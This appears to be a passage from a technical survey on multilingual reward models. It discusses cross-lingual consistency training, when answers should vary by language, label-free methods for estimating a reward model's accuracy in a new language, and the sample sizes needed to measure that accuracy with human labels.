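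A seven-billion-parameter model improved from 62.6 to 78.8 percent on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB, which tests cultural knowledge. Its general accuracy in those languages, measured on M-RewardBench, also rose, from 77.1 to 80.4 percent. The data probably mattered more than the written criteria, because another judge of the same size, trained on comparable data with an existing method, reached 75.5 percent on CARB, up from 54.6 with its original training.

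Developers can also train for the preferences of particular communities. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* weights training data to balance these preferences and reports gains of up to 7 points for reward models of minority preferences, across seven countries. The method requires preference data from each community, so it doesn't help a developer who has only English labels.

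### Arguments for consistency

Some researchers argue that the language of a question often should not affect the answer. If a user gives the same details in two languages and gets conflicting answers, at least one answer may be wrong, and the user has no way to tell which. Inconsistency tends to be worse in languages with less data, so their speakers encounter more of the errors.

*Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) applies this argument to questions about culture. In its example, a user who has said they are British asks about literature, and the language model answers with Shakespeare when asked in English and Cervantes when asked in Spanish. Resck et al. consider the switch a failure to follow instructions, because the user's nationality hasn't changed.

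Their remedy, C-3PO, needs no human labels:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question in eight languages.
2. The most common answer becomes the consensus, if at least two languages produced it and no other answer tied.
3. Each language gets a preference pair with the consensus as the preferred answer. The rejected answer is the model's own if it differed from the consensus, and otherwise a random alternative.
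4. DPO trains the model on these pairs, with all eight versions of a question in one batch.

The team measured consistency with a version of Fleiss' κ that counts invalid answers as disagreements. They also measured how often answers matched the country of the user described in the prompt. The table gives averages over eight nationalities.

| Language model | Consistency before | Consistency after | Match with user's country before | Match with user's country after |
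|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.324 | 0.409 | 42.4% | 43.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.424 | 0.473 | 49.9% | 43.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.618 | 0.664 | 58.4% | 55.9% |

Consistency improved in all three models, but only the smallest became more likely to give an answer suited to the user. Llama became almost 7 points worse at this, and when no user was described, its accuracy on cultural questions fell from 69.8 to 62.0 percent for the countries covered in training. A softer form of consensus recovered most of these losses.

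Agreement across languages is a weak substitute for a correct label, because a model that gives a Mexican user the typical American answer in all eight languages is perfectly consistent. The consensus answers favoured the United States more than the original models' answers did, by up to 4.1 points, although this didn't carry over to the trained models. Resck and colleagues trained language models, not separate reward models, but DPO also defines an implicit reward, so the method changes which answers receive high scores in each language.

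### Arguments for variation

Others think a model should preserve differences between languages. A Korean speaker who asks how to address a professor usually needs to know what a Korean professor would expect. A reward model that applies English speakers' preferences here would lead to worse advice, and could gradually make language models less useful for people outside the countries that supplied the labels. Kirk and colleagues found a related effect in simulations where one demographic group's ratings determined which language model everyone used. People outside that group tended to be less satisfied.

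The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Resck and colleagues limit their argument to users whose background is known. They say that adapting to the language is often appropriate when the background is unknown, and they warn that consistency training could suppress legitimate cultural differences.

Consistency is the right aim for matters of fact. The safe dose of a medicine for a given patient and the solution to an equation don't depend on the language of the question, so $p$ should be zero for correctness, even if readers prefer different styles of explanation. The same is true of facts about customs. "How do students in Korea usually write to professors?" has the same correct answer in English and Korean, and a reward model that ranks the answers differently in the two languages is wrong in at least one of them.

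Preferences can legitimately differ between languages when a request doesn't specify which custom applies. "Write a message to my professor" doesn't give the professor's country, but the language of the request is evidence about it. Suppose Korean and English customs call for different messages, and 90 percent of such requests in Korean concern professors in Korea, compared with 5 percent of those in English. A reward model that always applies the English custom is wrong for 90 percent of the Korean requests and 5 percent of the English ones. If it applies the custom associated with each language, it is wrong for 10 percent of the Korean requests and still 5 percent of the English ones. A model given the professor's country can be right for all of them.

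Language is therefore a useful default, but explicit information should override it. Training the model to give an answer and its translation equal scores is safest for factual questions and for prompts that specify the context. The same training on the request for a message, which gives no context, would push the model towards one custom and raise the sum of the two error rates from 15 percent to at least 95 percent.

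## Can accuracy in a new language be predicted without labels from it?

A developer can estimate a reward model's accuracy in a new language from unlabelled text, but every method relies on an assumption that the developer can't confirm from that text. On image and English-language benchmarks, the better methods miss the true accuracy by roughly 2 to 7 points on average. There is little sign that anyone has tried them on preference pairs in another language. Labelling 400 pairs gives similar precision under much weaker assumptions.

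### Distance between domains

One simple predictor is the proxy A-distance, the estimate of the H-divergence described earlier. It equals $2(1-2e)$, where $e$ is the error of a classifier trained to tell source inputs from target inputs. A larger distance should mean a larger drop in accuracy.

*Domain Divergences* (Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020) tested this measure and 11 others on 130 combinations of English source and target domains. The table shows how strongly the measures correlated with the drop in performance.

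| Task | Proxy A-distance | Best of the 12 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.48 | 0.48 (proxy A-distance) |
| Finding names | 0.43 | 0.50 (maximum mean discrepancy) |
| Judging sentiment | 0.54 | 0.72 (Rényi divergence between word frequencies) |

A correlation of 0.54 accounts for only 29 percent of the variation in performance drops, which is enough to flag a risky domain but not to predict the accuracy there.

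Kashyap and colleagues left out multilingual work because they thought distances between languages needed different measures. A classifier can perfectly separate English text from Korean, Thai or Arabic, so the proxy A-distance is 2 in each case and doesn't distinguish between these languages. Computing it from representations may give smaller values, but these would still include language offsets, which don't affect rankings. The distance can also rise or fall when a representation improves. In *Semi-supervised representation learning via dual autoencoders for domain adaptation* (2019), a new representation worked well on four datasets, but it raised the distance on one, lowered it on another and had mixed effects on the other two.

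Grammar may be a better guide to the distance between languages. *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (Harmsen, Garst and colleagues, 2026) uses 387 structural features to predict how much pretraining on one language helps another. Across 24 languages, predictions for a held-out language correlated at 0.705 with the reference scores. This fell to about 0.41 when both languages in a pair were new to the predictor. A control based on script, language family, region and the amount of Wikipedia text reached 0.62, and the sample was too small to show that grammar did better. These results are more encouraging than Wu and colleagues' failed attempt to predict transfer between reward models, but they concern pretraining. They might help a developer choose a source language, but they don't predict a reward model's accuracy.

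### The disagreement discrepancy

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, bound the error of one particular model instead of every model in a class. For a model $h$ and any other model $h'$, the disagreement discrepancy is

$$\Delta(h,h') = \varepsilon_T(h,h') - \varepsilon_S(h,h'),$$

the share of target inputs on which they disagree minus the share of source inputs. Let $y^*$ be the rule that always gives the right label. Disagreeing with $y^*$ is the same as making an error, so

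$$\varepsilon_T(h) = \varepsilon_S(h) + \Delta(h,y^*).$$

This is exact, but computing the last term requires target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg replace $y^*$ with a critic, a linear classifier trained to agree with $h$ on the source and disagree with it on the target. They assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of $y^*$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \hat\varepsilon_S(h) + \hat\Delta(h,h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4n_T)\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S n_T}},$$

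where the hats mark values measured on $n_S$ labelled source examples and $n_T$ unlabelled target examples.

Suppose a reward model misranks 10 percent of 2,000 English pairs, and the critic disagrees with it on 3 percent of the English pairs and 25 percent of 2,000 Korean pairs. The discrepancy is 22 points and the sampling term is 6 points at 95 percent confidence, so the Korean error is at most 10 + 22 + 6 = 38 percent.

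The bound has no $\lambda^*$ because the assumption about the critic replaces it. The paper acknowledges that, apart from sampling error, this assumption is equivalent to the bound. The argument for the assumption is that the true labels were not chosen to make the model fail, so a critic trained to find the worst case should usually find one worse than the true labels.

The assumption held up well on 11 image datasets. The table covers networks trained without domain-adversarial methods, and its last column shows how often the true error was no higher than the predicted error.

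| Method | Average gap from true error | True error within prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Critic reads the full representation | 28.1 points | 100% |
| Critic reads only the network's outputs | 15.0 points | 98.9% |
| The same, without the sampling term | 8.3 points | 75.6% |
| Estimate from the network's confidence (ATC) | 6.7 points | 30.0% |

The confidence-based estimate was closest on average, but it was too optimistic in 70 percent of cases. For networks trained with domain-adversarial methods, the bound in the second row held in only 75 percent of cases. Such training removes the differences that a critic would use, but it does not necessarily remove the errors. DIAL also trains representations to match, which is a reason to trust this bound less for models trained with it.

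Adapting the method to preference pairs looks straightforward. The critic would be a second linear head that takes the difference between the two answers' vectors, so a constant language offset cancels. It would be trained with the Bradley–Terry loss to prefer the reward model's choice in English pairs and the other answer in Korean pairs. The critic should disagree with the reward model most where the two Korean answers differ in ways that English training pairs rarely cover.

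However, the tighter version in the second row doesn't work for reward models, because a reward model has only one output per answer. A linear critic that takes the margin as input can only copy every ranking or reverse every ranking, and both give a discrepancy of 0. The developer would need to use the full representation, where the bound on images was on average 28 points above the actual error. With the same gap, a reward model with 28.5 percent error in Korean would get a bound of about 57 percent, which is higher than the 50 percent error of random guessing. Keeping only the main directions of the representation tightened the bound on images, but the bound stopped holding when too few directions were kept. No published study seems to have tested any version on preference pairs.

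### Accuracy and agreement on the line

Another method compares many models. On many image benchmarks, if we plot each model's target accuracy against its source accuracy, the points fall close to a straight line. This pattern is called accuracy on the line. Fitting the line requires target labels, but Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way around this. They measured how often pairs of neural networks gave the same output, which requires no labels, and found that source and target agreement fell on nearly the same line:

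$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{target}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{source}) + b.$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and applying it makes the relationship closer to linear. Suppose we estimate $a = 0.8$ and $b = -0.3$ from the agreement between several reward models on English and Korean pairs. A model with 90 percent accuracy in English should then have about 77 percent accuracy in Korean.

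Where the line held, the average error of such predictions was at most 2 points. On images of cancer tissue, neither accuracy nor agreement formed a line. A developer can therefore use unlabelled data to check whether agreement forms a line before trusting the prediction, although this check can be wrong.

This method needs more care with language models, because models fine-tuned from the same network tend to make the same mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) varied the starting weights of the final layer, the order of the training data, or the subset of that data used. Only different starting weights reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. On a shift from Wikipedia questions to Reddit questions, the accuracy predictions had an average relative error of 3.5 percent with different starting weights, 9.6 percent with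 different data orders and 13.9 percent with different subsets. Combining models built on different base networks also worked, but the method was unreliable for models used without fine-tuning.

Classifier reward models suit this method because they already get a new final layer. A developer would train several models from different starting weights and count how often each pair prefers the same answer, first in English and then in Korean. There appears to be no published test of this. Generative judges used without fine-tuning are poor candidates.

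Accuracy in one language can be linearly related to accuracy in another. *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on three multilingual benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. On each benchmark, a straight line relating source accuracy to target accuracy explained more than 94 percent of the variation in target accuracy. Reward models may behave similarly, since their English and multilingual scores on M-RewardBench are highly correlated. But on two of the three benchmarks, many newer models fell on a separate line, closer to equal accuracy in all languages, so a line fitted to older models would have underestimated their target accuracy.

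A more dangerous error occurs when all the models rely on the same misleading cue. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that agreement then systematically overestimates target accuracy. If every English-trained reward model has learned to favour short answers, they may agree on Korean pairs and all be wrong.

### Estimates from several judges

If models make independent errors, their accuracies can be calculated directly from how often they agree. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds on such a method to combine judges and reward models without labels. That method assumes that most of them do better than guessing and that, given the right label, any three make independent errors.

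For preference pairs in random order, the calculation is short. Let $u_i$ be twice model $i$'s accuracy minus 1, and $c_{ij}$ twice the agreement between models $i$ and $j$ minus 1. Independence implies $c_{ij} = u_i u_j$, so

$$u_1^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}.$$

If the agreement rates are 74, 66 and 62 percent, then $u_1^2 = 0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$, and model 1 is 90 percent accurate.

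Reward models trained on the same English preferences are unlikely to make independent errors. If three models are each 70 percent accurate but make mostly the same mistakes, they might agree on 90 percent of pairs. The formula would then estimate their accuracy at 95 percent. In tests on English-language tasks, the original method did worse than averaging the judges in 7 of 10 settings. Lee and colleagues improved the method by adjusting the scores to reduce a label-free measure of dependence. That measure uses the average product of three models' outputs, which is always zero for pairs in random order, so it can't detect shared errors in those comparisons. It could still work when models grade single answers as good or bad.

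*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adds a reliability parameter for each judge to the Bradley–Terry model and estimates it together with the quality of the compared language models. This can identify a judge that is noisier than the others, but a preference that all the judges share would be counted as quality.

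A developer with only one judge can check its consistency across languages. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) measured how often judges' verdicts in 22 languages matched their own English verdicts. Jev was nearly as consistent as GPT-6.1 in languages with moderate or large amounts of data, but the gap was wider in most low-resource languages. *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026) generated comparable conversations in Finno-Ugric languages and tested whether a judge ranked the models that wrote them in the same order in each language.

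Consistency across languages limits accuracy only loosely. If a reward model is 90 percent accurate in English and makes the same choice on 85 percent of the Korean translations, its Korean accuracy is between 75 and 95 percent, assuming the correct preferences are the same in both languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* lists studies that used a weaker check, testing only whether a judge was consistent with itself, without comparing it to human judgments or reporting results by language.

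### Changes in preference that leave the text unchanged

All these methods use only English labels, unlabelled text and model outputs, so the argument behind the impossibility theorems applies to them too. Suppose Korean readers reversed their preference in a tenth of all pairs, and the reward model had ranked all of those pairs correctly. Its accuracy would fall by 10 percentage points, but every label-free estimate would stay the same. Each estimate would therefore be wrong by at least 5 points either before or after the change. An upper bound on the model's error could hold in both cases, but only if it were at least 10 points above the true error before the change.

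*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes a related distinction between changes a language model can capture from text and changes it can't. Changes in readers' preferences are often of the second kind. Korean text contains hints about these preferences, such as how students write to their professors, but using those hints as labels means assuming that people prefer the kind of message they write.

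### The price of labels

Asking Korean readers tests their preferences directly. Suppose a developer draws 400 pairs at random from the intended use and gets independent labels for them. At 95 percent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality and the normal approximation (for an accuracy of 80 percent) give margins of error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \cdot 400}} \approx 0.068 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \cdot 0.2}{400}} \approx 0.039.$$

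Hoeffding's inequality holds for any accuracy and any sample size. The normal approximation is usually good enough at this size.

| Labelled pairs | Hoeffding | Normal approximation at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±13.6 points | ±7.8 points |
| 400 | ±6.8 points | ±3.9 points |
| 1,600 | ±3.4 points | ±2.0 points |

If three readers judge each pair and take five minutes each, 400 pairs require 100 hours of work. That is far less work than labeling a training set, and the developer doesn't have to train extra reward models or a critic. For most languages with available annotators, labeling these pairs seems clearly better than relying on a label-free estimate.

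Label-free estimates are more useful when a developer has to cover many languages. The developer can use them to decide which languages to test first, and can use labels from some languages to measure how inaccurate the estimates tend to be. *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts* (2026) constructs confidence intervals for an unlabelled domain from a proxy measure and data from labelled domains. Applying this method to a new language requires the proxy's error there to resemble its errors in the languages already tested.

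The 400 pairs measure accuracy only for the kind of prompts and answers they came from. A sample of everyday requests gives little information about accuracy on law or code, and splitting the 400 pairs evenly among four subjects leaves 100 for each. Some failures are also too specific for a general sample to reveal. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) tested reward models on 69 distribution shifts, including 15 designed to expose particular failures. Even the better training methods did about as well as guessing, or worse, on 6 of those 15. In one kind of failure, reward models often chose the wrong answer when the prompt offered $100 for answering incorrectly.

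The test also doesn't cover answers produced by optimizing against the reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy may mislead when the language model's own answers differ substantially from those in the benchmark. Suppose 1 in 100 Korean answers has a flaw that the reward model scores far too highly. Only about 2 percent of random pairs contain such an answer, so the flaw would barely affect the measured accuracy. But 47 percent of 64-answer samples contain at least one, and best-of-64 selection would then choose a flawed answer. Using several reward models together helps but doesn't remove all such errors, according to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026). To find them, the developer needs new labels for the answers that the system selects or that the language model writes after training.
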